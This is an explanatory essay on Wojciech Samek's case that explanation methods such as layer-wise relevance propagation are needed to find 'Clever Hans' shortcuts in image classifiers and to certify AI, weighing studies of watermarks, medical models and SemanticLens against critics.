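# Wojciech Samek on explanation as the basis of trustworthy and certifiable AI

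## What does Samek argue, and why does he think test scores are not enough?

Wojciech Samek has argued since at least 2019 that a good test score is not reason enough to rely on an AI model where mistakes have serious consequences, and that someone also has to examine how the model reaches its answers. He helped to build the field of explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods for showing what a trained AI model bases its outputs on, or what the parts of the model represent. He is a professor at the Technical University of Berlin and jointly heads the AI department at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), a research institute also in Berlin. His staff page, Fraunhofer HHI's *Wojciech Samek*, lists a doctorate from the Technical University in 2014 and two edited books on explanation, from 2019 and 2022.

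### Black boxes and a horse

A neural network learns to sort X-rays into healthy and diseased from examples, not from rules that someone wrote down. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the network's outputs fit the examples. The result is usually a black box, meaning that people can see the model's inputs and outputs but do not understand how it gets from one to the other. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses Anders Søgaard's distinction between "training opacity", where experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's settings, and "inference opacity", where they cannot say why the model turns a particular input into a particular output.

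Samek's best-known work aims to reduce inference opacity. In 2015 a team led by Samek and his Berlin colleague Klaus-Robert Müller developed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* describes as the first general method for explaining the decisions of neural networks. LRP starts from the model's output score and passes it backwards through the network, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution, until every input pixel has a share. Plotting these shares as colours produces a heatmap. For a picture that a network has labelled "rooster", the heatmap highlights the red comb and wattle.

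Without such a method, developers mostly judge a model by its test score, which is how often it gets the right answer on data they collected but held back from training. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate what can go wrong with the example of Clever Hans, a horse that became a scientific sensation around 1900 because he seemed able to count. Hans was actually picking up the answer from the questioner's reactions, and this worked about 90 percent of the time, so anyone who saw only his score would have concluded that he could count.

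A Clever Hans predictor is a model that likewise gives right answers for a wrong reason, by using a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in its data. Samek and Müller mention a network, trained on a thousand categories, that never learned to distinguish a dumbbell from the arm lifting it. Another recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding around the images. Samek's favourite case is a classifier that identified horses by a copyright watermark. Such models do well on their test sets because the test images tend to come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same cues.

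### Four reasons, and a limit

Finding these predictors is the first of four reasons Samek and Müller give for explanation. They claim that an explanation can sometimes expose the fault from a single test image, because the heatmap visibly highlights the wrong thing, whereas ordinary evaluation needs a large test set.

Samek and Müller's next reason is trust and verifiability. They think a diagnostic system that advises a doctor should explain its findings, as a radiologist does in a written report. When a system makes the decision itself, as in autonomous driving, they think it is even more important that people can follow its reasoning and check that it is not a Clever Hans.

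Samek and Müller also see explanations as a prerequisite for new insights. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that decided the game and that an expert called "not a human move". If a model has found a pattern that people missed, they need a way to extract it. In science the pattern often matters more than the prediction, and Samek and Müller think this is why many fields stayed so long with linear models, which researchers can interpret directly. Samek's more recent example is a new structural class of antibiotics that researchers found with the help of explainable models.

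The last reason is legislation. Samek and Müller read Articles 13, 14 and 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to explanation, so someone refused a loan by a bank's AI system could in principle ask why. They admit that nobody yet knew how this would work in practice. Samek has since cited the EU AI Act as well.

Of these reasons, only the search for Clever Hans predictors and the wish to verify decisions concern whether people should rely on a model. A law can require explanations even when a model is sound, and a chemist may want them from a model that nobody will deploy.

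Samek and Müller think the need for explanations depends on how serious a single error would be. If a phone camera fails to recognise a face, or a translation service produces a clumsy sentence, the consequences are "rather unspectacular", and good performance is enough. Where one wrong decision can endanger life or lose a great deal of money, they say only that relying on an incomprehensible system "may not be an option". They name certification as a possible use of explanations and leave the details to future work.

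That line was easier to draw in 2019 than it is now. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, point out that people put large general-purpose models to uses that nobody considered during training. The same model may polish a holiday postcard and summarise a patient's file, so its developers cannot decide in advance which side of the line it falls on.

### The argument in steps

Stripped of its examples, the case against relying on test scores runs roughly like this:

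1. Where one wrong decision can do grave harm, people should rely on a model only if they have good grounds to expect it to work under the conditions of actual use.
2. A high test score shows that the model answers correctly on data that resemble the test data.
3. A model can earn that score through a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training and test data but not in actual use.
4. The score alone does not separate such a model from one that has learned the task.
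5. Explanations can show which cue a model uses.
6. So in high-stakes uses a test score is not sufficient, and people should examine explanations as well.

Premises 1 to 4 support the first half of the conclusion, which is hard to dispute. The second half is less secure, because premise 5 supports only the claim that explanations are useful. To show that they are necessary, Samek would need a further premise, that no other kind of check exposes the wrong cue. Samek and Müller come close to asserting this when they write that with a black box it is "very difficult to unmask such predictors", but they don't say it is impossible.

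### The medicines objection

In *Explainable AI*, a 2025 interview published by Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, the interviewer asks Samek whether people need to understand AI to trust it. Samek acknowledges a common objection to his position, which is that people don't need to understand AI as long as it is evaluated well, since they also take medicines whose exact mechanism nobody has fully worked out.

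In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London disputes the claim that trust requires a system to justify its recommendations from causal knowledge of its domain. Medicine itself often lacks that knowledge. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, gives lithium as the stock example and argues that the gap extends well beyond that case. By some estimates, up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. The review concludes that existing arguments do not make explainability necessary where a human stays in the loop, but it accepts that fundamental rights and procedural fairness rule out black-box systems that make decisions without a human.

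Samek argues that AI lacked good evaluation. For years, developers judged models only by performance metrics. Explanation methods then revealed that some models with good scores "cheat", as he puts it. His example is the watermark.

This is a strong reply as a comment on how developers have behaved, but it does not show that explanation is necessary. A drug trial is a much stricter test than a held-out test set. Researchers give the drug to new patients and compare them with others who did not receive it. They assign patients to the two groups at random, so a hidden difference between the groups is unlikely to produce the result. A test set drawn from the same collection as the training data has no such protection. The objector can therefore accept everything Samek says about watermarks and ask for better tests, such as images from other sources or images with the suspect cue removed. A better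 test was enough to expose Clever Hans, without any examination of the horse's inner workings. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask the horse questions to which they did not know the answers, and its ability vanished.

Still, Pfungst had a particular cue in mind. To remove a misleading cue from thousands of images, testers must first know what it is, and Samek and Müller observe that even a person who checked the images could easily overlook it. An explanation can point to a possible cue. The best version of Samek's position seems to be that explanations help testers decide what to test when they would otherwise be guessing. This is a claim about what works in practice, and its strength depends on how often explanations reveal faults that a sensible programme of tests would have missed.

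In *Nachvollziehbare KI* (roughly "comprehensible AI"), a German white paper of June 2025, Samek, Schmid and their co-authors in effect concede that in many cases explainability is not strictly necessary, because people often trust what proves reliable and behaves as they expect. They give the example of a guide dog, whose owner does not know in detail how it recognises a zebra crossing but trusts that the trainers prepared it well.

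### Two kinds of trust

The guide dog example also shows that "trust" is ambiguous. It can mean justified confidence, which is having good reasons to expect that the dog, or the model, will do its job, or it can mean a user's willingness to accept a decision. One often occurs without the other, since people accept advice from bad sources and reject it from good ones.

Samek and Müller's 2019 chapter treats justified confidence and reassurance together, under the heading of trust and verifiability. They first say that explanations let people check that a system solves its problem in a robust and safe way. A paragraph later they turn to a "social dimension". They grant that a patient with no medical knowledge cannot use an explanation to verify anything, but say that explanations "usually make us feel better" because they bring us into the decision. From this they conclude that an AI system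 that interacts with humans should be explainable.

An explanation of that kind would comfort the patient equally if the model were a Clever Hans. The conclusion also goes beyond the limit set earlier in the chapter, since a translation app interacts with humans too. Elsewhere in the chapter, Samek and Müller suggest that developers could smooth and simplify heatmaps for ordinary users, which would lose some information but could help to foster trust in the technology. Developers, who need to find faults, should get the full-resolution version, including the evidence against the prediction. Ordinary users, who are least able to judge a model, would therefore get less information about it than developers while being given more encouragement to trust it.

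By 2024 Samek had drawn the distinction more sharply, in a paper with Przemyslaw Biecek, an XAI researcher in Warsaw, that divides the field into two cultures. RED XAI, short for research, explore and debug, serves developers and auditors who want to question a model. Its explanations can be complicated, provided they are faithful to the model and somebody can act on them. BLUE XAI takes its letters from responsible models, legal issues, trust and ethics. It serves customers, patients and other lay users, mostly while the model is in use, and its explanations have to be simple. The colours come from IT security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weak points and a blue team defends it.

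Biecek and Samek think BLUE XAI dominates the recent survey literature, and that this does damage. Reviewers ask for user studies of tools that no end user will ever see. One of the five fallacies they reject is that explanations must be aimed at users and increase their trust. They argue that many users have neither the wish nor the training to read an explanation, and that fostering trust is only one motive among several. They don't reject trust-building, but reassuring patients is no longer central to their case for explanation.

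In the paper, Biecek and Samek also respond to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that are interpretable from the start. They assign her criticism to BLUE XAI, where explanations can make a model seem sound when it may not work, and they grant that explanations for lay users can produce "unsubstantiated trust". RED XAI, they say, has different aims and suits any model. This response is only partly satisfying, because an explanation that misdescribes the model will mislead a developer as readily as a patient. RED XAI therefore needs faithful explanations even more than BLUE XAI does. Biecek and Samek also introduce their claim that better understanding is necessary for truly reliable AI with "we strongly believe", and they do not supply the premise missing from the 2019 argument.

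Samek's later work has stayed mostly on the RED side. In the slides for his keynote *Inspecting AI Like Engineers*, Samek (2025) calls for understanding the black box "at component-level", much as engineers account for the parts of an aircraft. In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek (2025) place explanation beside verification and control.

### Explanations in front of doctors

Experiments are needed to show whether explanations help professionals, and Samek has co-authored a small study that bears on this. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, trained a neural network to sort images from the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. Its accuracy was 0.953 on held-out test images and 0.880 on 100 images from two other collections. The team produced several kinds of explanation. GradCAM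 draws a heatmap of where in the image the network responds. TCAV scores how much a concept chosen by the researchers, such as "polyp" or "instrument", matters for a whole class of images. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which comes from Samek's group and extends LRP, draws a separate heatmap for each concept, and a related technique groups similar predictions around typical examples.

Five experienced gastroenterologists, all familiar with machine learning, answered a nine-question survey about these explanations. Four wanted explanations but differed on which kind. One preferred GradCAM, another would choose between GradCAM and CRP according to the task, a third liked the tables that link concepts to typical images, and a fourth wanted three methods together. The fifth wanted no explanations during procedures and thought they would be more useful to scientists. Three of the five disliked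 the CRP heatmaps, which contain more information than the GradCAM ones, and several doctors wanted explanations to be as simple as possible. Storås and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not ready for the clinic but can be valuable to developers and researchers.

Five questionnaires are too few to settle much. The study recorded what doctors thought of the explanations, but did not measure whether they diagnose better with them than without. Such opinions reflect acceptance more than justified confidence, and one participant's comment shows how the two can differ. If a heatmap highlights something other than what the doctor is looking at, the doctor may lose trust in a model that is right.

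The CRP heatmaps suggested to the developers that the network was treating medical instruments as a sign that an image was normal, though an instrument is not evidence of health. To check, the team cut instruments out of some images and pasted them into others. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 0.943 to 0.783, while accuracy on normal images rose slightly, from 0.949 to 0.967. An instrument in the picture therefore made the network more likely to miss disease. Samek's point is that the ordinary test score had not revealed this fault. But another explanation method, TCAV, had rated the instrument concept insignificant, so the team needed to test the model's behaviour to decide which method was right.

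The 2025 white paper says that XAI can explain only aspects of a model's behaviour, and that a complete explanation of a complex AI system is unrealistic and not always needed. It argues that nobody should demand full and sensible explanations from machines, since people often fail to give them for their own decisions. It also says that users should trust a system neither too much nor too little, especially in fields such as medical diagnosis and the courts.

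## Can explanations reveal faults that accuracy scores hide?

In the endoscopy study, a heatmap led the researchers to a fault that the test score had not shown. How far heatmaps can be relied on for this depends on what they measure and whether the faults they suggest are real.

### How LRP divides up a score

Researchers call the shares that LRP passes back through a network relevance. For each step from one layer to the layer below, the rule is:

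Rⱼ = Σₖ ( zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ ) × Rₖ

Here k is a neuron in the layer LRP has already processed, and Rₖ is its relevance. The rule calculates Rⱼ, the relevance of a neuron j in the layer below. The term zⱼₖ is j's contribution to the activation of k, usually j's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The sum over i adds the contributions of all the lower neurons that feed into k, so the fraction is j's share of that total. Since j may feed several neurons, the outer sum adds the relevance it receives from each of them.

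Suppose the output neuron for "horse" has a relevance of 0.9 and only two neurons feed into it. One responds to a watermark and contributes 2, and the other responds to a horse and contributes 1. The watermark neuron makes two thirds of the total contribution, so it receives two thirds of the relevance, which is 0.6, and the horse neuron receives the remaining 0.3. Repeating this step down to the pixels spreads the 0.6 over the watermark and the 0.3 over the horse. No relevance is lost, so the pixel values add up to 0.9.

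In practice, positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel out, leaving a denominator close to zero. Researchers therefore use variants of the rule. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator, and LRP-αβ handles positive and negative contributions separately.

The explanation describes how the network arrived at one score. It does not show what the network would do without the watermark, because the other neurons might compensate for its absence. To find out, someone has to remove the watermark and run the network again.

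### The horse classifier

Samek's watermark example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which he co-wrote with Müller and others. The paper compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network pretrained on a much larger image collection. The other was a linear classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique for statistically summarising small patches of an image. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above pictures without, was 81.60 percent for the deep network and 80.45 percent for the Fisher vector classifier.

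For the same photograph, a deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while a Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

When the team then cut the tag out of the picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse. These edits are better evidence than the heatmap that prompted them because they show how the classifier's output changes when only the tag is altered.

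Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one by one, so Lapuschkin and his co-authors also introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It computes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. Large gaps between successive eigenvalues, which are numbers that the clustering produces, indicate how many well-separated groups there are. A person then looks at the groups and decides whether each reflects a sensible strategy. For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, SpRAy produced four:

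- a horse, usually with a rider
- a copyright tag in an upright picture
- a copyright tag in a wide picture
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping

SpRAy also found the aeroplane fault in the deep network, the better of the two models. The network was partly relying on the plain blue strips that padded aeroplane pictures to a square. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The team had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

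The paper also bears on the premise missing from Samek's argument, that no other kind of check exposes the wrong cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that judging a model by its behaviour on independent test data is "theoretically valid". They object on practical grounds that testers cannot try every variation of an image and that test sets are often small and unrepresentative. The tag supports their objection, since years of results on a popular benchmark had not exposed it. But those results came from people comparing scores, few of whom were looking for a fault.

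### Faults that spread to other models

The horse classifier was made for a single benchmark. Many newer systems build on a foundation model, a general-purpose network that other developers adapt to their own tasks, and a fault in that network can pass into every system built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, a 2024 preprint, Kauffmann, Dippel, Samek and colleagues looked for such faults in models that learn without labels for a particular task.

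In one experiment, a COVID-19 detector built on PubMedCLIP, a network trained to match medical images with their captions, had an accuracy of 88.6 percent, averaged over positive and negative cases. Its X-rays came from an older archive with no COVID cases and a newer collection with both positive and negative cases. On the newer collection alone, accuracy was 75.2 percent, and the detector wrongly flagged 40 percent of the negative images. BiLRP, an extension of LRP that shows why a network represents two images as similar, traced the similarity between COVID images to text printed on both.

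That 40 percent amounts to about ten images, because the test set had only 25 negatives from the newer collection. Splitting the score by source would also have revealed the problem, without an explanation. Kauffmann and colleagues accept this, but point out that BiLRP did not require information about where an image came from. This is a fair reply, because developers cannot always tell in advance which split to make.

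A comparison of three general image models is more persuasive. CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins had the same type of network architecture but were trained differently. BiLRP showed that, for a pair of garbage truck photographs, CLIP relied on a logo in the corner while the other two relied on the truck. The team then put a logo on every truck picture. As the explanations had indicated, the classifier built on CLIP suffered most, with accuracy falling from 85.0 to 80.5 percent. Accuracy fell only from 74.8 to 74.5 percent for SimCLR and stayed at 80.2 percent for Barlow Twins.

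The results for fish are less clear. BiLRP showed that all three models responded to the people in the pictures and not to the fish. When the team kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell by 7.5 points for Barlow Twins, 3.6 for SimCLR and 2.7 for CLIP. An ordinary network trained with labels also lost 2.0 points, so part of the drop may be because these pictures are harder to classify.

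D2Neighbors, a simple model for factory inspection, marks a product as defective when its photograph differs too much from photographs of sound products. Heatmaps showed that its decisions depended partly on fine-grained noise in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out this noise, the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4 to 26 percent.

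To repair these models, the team removed the internal features of CLIP that responded most to text, and blurred the input to D2Neighbors and PatchCore, a more sophisticated inspection model. The table gives accuracy for CLIP and the F1 score for the other two. The F1 score reflects both missed defects and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

| Model | Original data | Changed data | After repair, original data | After repair, changed data |
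|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, defects | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, defects | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The repairs did not reduce accuracy on these tasks, but these were favourable cases because recognising a truck does not require reading and the noise carried no useful information. The same repair might reduce accuracy if a developer needed CLIP to read signs.

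### Repairing medical models

In medicine, misleading cues are often harder to separate from the features a model should use. For example, photographs of harmless skin lesions include colourful plasters more often than photographs of melanoma do, so a network can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, with Samek as a senior author, tested a procedure called Reveal2Revise on such cases. Developers look for a suspicious cue, build a representation of it inside the network, alter the network so that it relies less on the cue, and test it again.

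The study used skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. The data already contained cues such as rulers and pacemakers, and the team added another to one class in each dataset: a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, a timestamp, extra brightness and a burst of static. At least one method revealed each cue the team considered, but no method was good at finding all of them. Rulers formed a group when the researchers clustered relevance inside the network, but were scattered when they clustered heatmaps of the input, because a ruler can lie anywhere in a picture. The timestamp and the static were hard to see as outliers because so much of the class contained them that relying on them was the network's normal behaviour.

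Explanation also helped the team find gaps in the data's labels. They represented each cue as a concept activation vector, a direction in the network's internal activations that separates images with the cue from images without it. By ranking images along this direction, they found pictures with rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed.

The repairs worked less well than in the factory. The team compared accuracy on clean test images with accuracy on images that had the planted cue in every class, so that the cue could no longer help identify the class. One method, reactive P-ClArC, suppresses the cue only in images that seem to contain it. After this repair, accuracy dropped from 0.97 on clean images to 0.92 on altered ones for the digestive tract, and from 0.81 to 0.76 for chest X-rays. For skin it dropped from 0.87 to 0.60, so the black circle still greatly reduced the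 repaired model's accuracy.

Suppressing the cue in every image, whether or not it is present, also hurt performance. On clean images of the digestive tract, this version of the method scored 0.83, while the reactive version scored 0.97. Pahde and colleagues call such losses "collateral damage" and explain that the network represents the cue and genuine medical signs in overlapping ways, so removing one weakens the other. They also say experts still have to judge which unusual patterns are faults, since a rare strategy may be medically sound.

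### Would the heatmap have shown the watermark anyway?

All of this assumes that a heatmap highlights a watermark because the model uses it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of that assumption. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a dataset with 4,800 photographs of each animal. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs, so it was a useful cue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks.

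The researchers scored each network by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random dog photograph above a random cat photograph. The networks that could use the watermark did so. Their score fell from 0.92 on data like their training data to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. If heatmaps show what a model has learned, those of the other networks should have given the watermark much less weight.

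The explanations did not reveal whether a network had learned to rely on the watermark. Five explanation methods, including two variants of LRP with the settings used in the 2019 study, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whichever data the network had trained on, and the values were highest for networks trained without watermarks. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45 and 67 percent of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been a useful or an uninformative cue in training explained only 2 or 3 percent.

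Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mainly follow whatever stands out in the picture, much as a simple edge detector does. As a further check, they reversed the brightness scale so that high values stood for dark pixels. Networks trained on these otherwise identical pictures performed equally well, but LRP-ε gave the watermarked area less importance than before, while LRP-αβ still gave it more.

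A conspicuous feature can cause explanation methods to miss faults as well as raise false alarms. In a second study, the cue was the overall brightness of pictures of animals and vehicles. The scores of networks that learned this shortcut fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness stopped indicating the class. Four of the five methods gave little sign of the shortcut, because the importance they assigned to brightness depended mostly on how bright the test picture was. The fifth, deconvolution, showed a small difference in the right direction.

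Even a heatmap that correctly shows what a model uses can mislead. Suppose a watermark lies across the animal in some photos and is equally common on cats and dogs. The watermark alone can't help tell the two apart, but a good model may use it to subtract its effect from the pixels underneath. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. A developer who mistook the highlighted watermark for a Clever Hans cue and stopped the model from using it could make a sound model worse. Stefan Haufe and others argued in 2024 that such problems persist in XAI because researchers rarely define formally what a correct explanation would be. A common test of an explanation is to delete the features it rates highly and measure how far performance drops, but this test also favors methods that highlight suppressors.

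The experiment used only one type of network and ignored whether a highlighted region counted for or against a class. LRP makes that distinction, which might have helped to separate the networks. Also, if conspicuousness alone determined what a heatmap highlights, the deep network's heatmap in 2019 should have highlighted the copyright tag, but it highlighted the horse and rider. That comparison is imperfect, because the team used different LRP rules for the two classifiers. The truck comparison is better, because the three models shared an architecture and the researchers kept LRP's default settings, and the logo test supported the difference between the explanations. But BiLRP explains similarity between two images, not the score for a class, and the logo finding comes from a few example pairs.

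The discovery of the copyright tag still stands, because the edited pictures established that the Fisher vector classifier relied on it. Clark and colleagues weaken the case for the earlier step, using a heatmap to decide what to edit. A highlighted watermark is a reason to run a test, but their evidence suggests it adds little to what a person would suspect from seeing the watermark in the picture. The same doubt may apply to SpRAy. The watermark was a dominant pattern across the heatmaps of all three kinds of network, so clustering would probably have picked it out even for a network that had not learned to rely on it.

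### Would simpler models avoid the problem?

Rudin's advice to use interpretable models from the start where the stakes are high looks more attractive after these results, because people can read such models directly, without a separate heatmap. Biecek and Samek reply that dividing models into transparent ones and black boxes is "false and harmful". They consider it false because linear models and decision trees also become hard to analyse, with as few as ten parameters, and real applications often use hundreds or thousands of variables. They consider it harmful because it suggests that a transparent model must be correct and free of bias.

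The Fisher vector classifier illustrates Biecek and Samek's point, since its last stage was linear and its reliance on the copyright tag still went unnoticed. Suppressor variables also occur in linear models, so a person who reads the weights directly can make the same mistake as one who reads a heatmap. But Biecek and Samek's reply shows only that transparency comes in degrees. A model with eight variables may still be much easier to check than a deep network, and they give no reason to prefer the network when the simpler model performs as well.

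They also reject the idea of a single true explanation that every method should approximate. Different methods address different questions, and a heatmap that misses the tumour an expert has outlined may accurately represent a bad model. They would judge a method by whether it brings a measurable benefit. That standard suits RED XAI when developers use explanations to find leads, because a false lead wastes one test. It is weaker when the explanations show nothing suspicious and somebody wants to rely on that.

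### Finding a fault and showing that none is left

One good experiment, such as pasting a tag onto an image of a car, can establish that a model has a fault. To show that no serious fault remains, developers would need to know how often their search misses one. Lapuschkin, Kauffmann and their respective co-authors report the faults they found, but those reports can't show how many they missed. Testing with planted cues comes closer to measuring this, but Pahde and colleagues knew what they had planted and could try different methods until one revealed it. A stricter test would not tell inspectors what the cue was, would include models with no planted fault, and would count both misses and false alarms. Even then, the measured rates would apply only to faults similar to the planted ones.

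The aeroplane padding shows how much people can miss when they inspect heatmaps. Before SpRAy, experts in the method had examined the deep network's heatmaps for every class in the benchmark. Had they stopped there, they would have reported that the model relied on much the same features as people do to recognise horses, boats and aeroplanes, and the padding fault would have remained.

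## Could explanation make AI certifiable, and does EU law require it?

A certifier has to decide whether a whole system meets its requirements, which is harder than finding one fault. Aviation authorities routinely certify aeroplanes, and Samek wants AI developers to learn from how engineers make that possible. In the 2025 keynote, Samek describes engineered systems as modular. People build them step by step, each component has a known function, and the result "can be validated and certified".

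A trained neural network also has parts, but nobody chose what they do. Samek proposes component-level validation, in which researchers find out what the individual parts encode and check whether the right ones drive the network's decisions.

### What the aeroplane comparison leaves out

An engineer can test a wheel brake against its specification and knows which other parts its failure would affect. A neuron has no specification, so researchers can only describe what it seems to respond to, and their description may be wrong or incomplete.

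Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, interviewed 15 specialists in explanation and certification. One interviewee named two assumptions that have helped people certify conventional safety-critical software. The "uniformity hypothesis" is that a test on a few well-chosen inputs indicates how the program handles all inputs of the same kind. The "competent programmer hypothesis" is that a skilled person wrote the program, so its errors will not look random. Neither assumption is safe for a neural network, because it is hard to say which inputs are of the same kind and nobody wrote the decision rule. Labelling the neurons does not restore these assumptions, because someone would still have to show that the network treats inputs alike when they activate the same components.

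Engineers also do more than identify parts. Fresz and colleagues give the example of IEC 61508, a standard for electronic systems with a safety function. It prescribes a development process and its documentation. For random faults, it also requires engineers to assess components numerically against a maximum probability of failure, which nobody can do for a neuron labelled "ragged border".

### How SemanticLens describes a network

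*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents the tool that Samek's keynote is about. Samek is the paper's last-named author. SemanticLens first runs a collection of images through a trained network and keeps the images that activate each neuron most strongly. It then uses concept relevance propagation to crop each image to the region that matters to the neuron.

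A second network, a foundation model such as CLIP, turns each cropped image into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. CLIP learned from images and their captions, so a picture of a dog and the word "dog" receive similar vectors. SemanticLens averages the vectors of a neuron's images:

ϑₖ = (1/m) × Σ F(x)

Here ϑₖ is the vector for neuron k, F(x) is the foundation model's vector for the cropped image x, and m is the number of images. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, 30 images per neuron were enough for a stable average. SemanticLens compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

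Users can then search the network as they would a photo library. A query for "watermark" returns the neurons whose vectors lie closest to that word, after SemanticLens subtracts their similarity to an empty query. A developer can therefore check whether any neuron encodes watermarks without first noticing one in a heatmap.

SemanticLens can also label neurons from a list of concepts. Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred neurons related to dogs in ResNet50v2, a widely used image classifier, but none for two breeds of cattle, Angus and Hereford. They also found that a less extensively trained version used a single mop-like concept to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, whereas ResNet50v2 had a separate concept for the dog.

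For an audit, people list the concepts a network should use for a class and those it should not. SemanticLens compares every neuron with both lists. Concept relevance propagation calculates how much each neuron contributes to the predictions, because a network can encode a watermark without using it for a given decision. For the class "ox", the classifier relied on horns and rough fur, but also on carts, palm trees and Indian people, who often appear beside oxen in the training photographs. Dreyer and colleagues audited 26 more classes and found background or misleading concepts in every one.

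They then generated pictures that contained the misleading concepts but no ox. The weakness the audit had found mattered little when a picture contained only one concept. The "ox" score still separated these pictures from real ox photographs almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98 (1 would be perfect). The weakness mattered more with all three concepts together, when the AUC fell to 0.91 and the network ranked "ox" among its top five answers for more than half the pictures.

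### Neurons with several jobs

The aeroplane comparison is weakest for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Dreyer and colleagues found several such neurons in VGG-16, an older image network. Their measurements also suggest that transformers, the architecture behind most current large models, have more polysemantic neurons than comparable older designs.

Averaging can hide such a neuron's rarer role. Suppose that 27 of its 30 images show fur and three show a ruler, and that the foundation model represents fur and rulers as vectors at right angles. The average then has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with fur and only 0.11 with rulers. A search for rulers would probably miss the neuron, though a ruler activates it strongly. Dreyer and colleagues score polysemanticity by splitting a neuron's images into two groups and measuring how far apart the groups are. An auditor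 can use this score to spot an unreliable label, but not to determine which role a given decision used. They also note that SemanticLens can be applied to combinations of neurons, which may separate the roles better.

### The melanoma audit

Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule, which stands for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to check whether a VGG-16 network trained on skin photographs had learned matching concepts, such as a ragged border or a blue-white veil. The network had learned several, but it had also learned to use reddish skin and blue plasters as signs that a lesion was not melanoma and, to a lesser degree, measuring scales as a sign that it was.

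The team tried two repairs. First, they pruned, or switched off, the neurons they had linked to such artefacts, 40 of the 512 in the network's penultimate layer. Separately, they removed affected photographs from the training data and retrained the network with artefacts pasted in at random, so that the artefacts no longer indicated the diagnosis. Both repairs raised accuracy on clean test images, and accuracy on melanomas rose from 71.4 to 72.8 percent.

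Pruning barely reduced the artefacts' influence on the network. When the team tinted the test photographs red, the pruned network's accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by more than 20 percent. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive.

This result counts against the comparison with aeroplanes. If an engineer removes an aeroplane part whose function is fully known, the aeroplane loses that function. When the researchers removed the neurons they had labelled, most of the behaviour remained, so other neurons must have been contributing to it. The error was also in an unexpected direction, since the audit had linked red skin to the "not melanoma" answer and a red tint should have made that answer more likely. Perhaps an artificial tint differs from the red skin in the neuron's example images, but even then the labels did not predict what the network would do.

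An audit of this kind also depends on the foundation model that supplies the labels. For skin photographs the team used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions, and they would need something similar for any other specialised field. In user studies with more than 200 participants, SemanticLens's scores for the clarity, similarity and polysemanticity of concepts agreed well with human judgments, with correlations above 0.74, but for similarity the agreement varied with the foundation model. Those studies used everyday photographs, so they do not show that the labels in a medical audit are right. An auditor who uses CLIP is also trusting a model that is itself a black box, and that Samek and others had caught relying on a logo to recognise garbage trucks.

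Samek writes in his slides that a human is no longer needed in the loop. This is true of the labelling, but people still choose which concepts are valid and have to inspect the neurons that match nothing on either list.

### After-the-fact explanations and future behaviour

In the 2025 white paper, Samek and Schmid write that XAI does not allow predictions and can only offer explanations after the fact. This limit matters for certification because a certificate concerns what a system will do with patients it has not yet seen.

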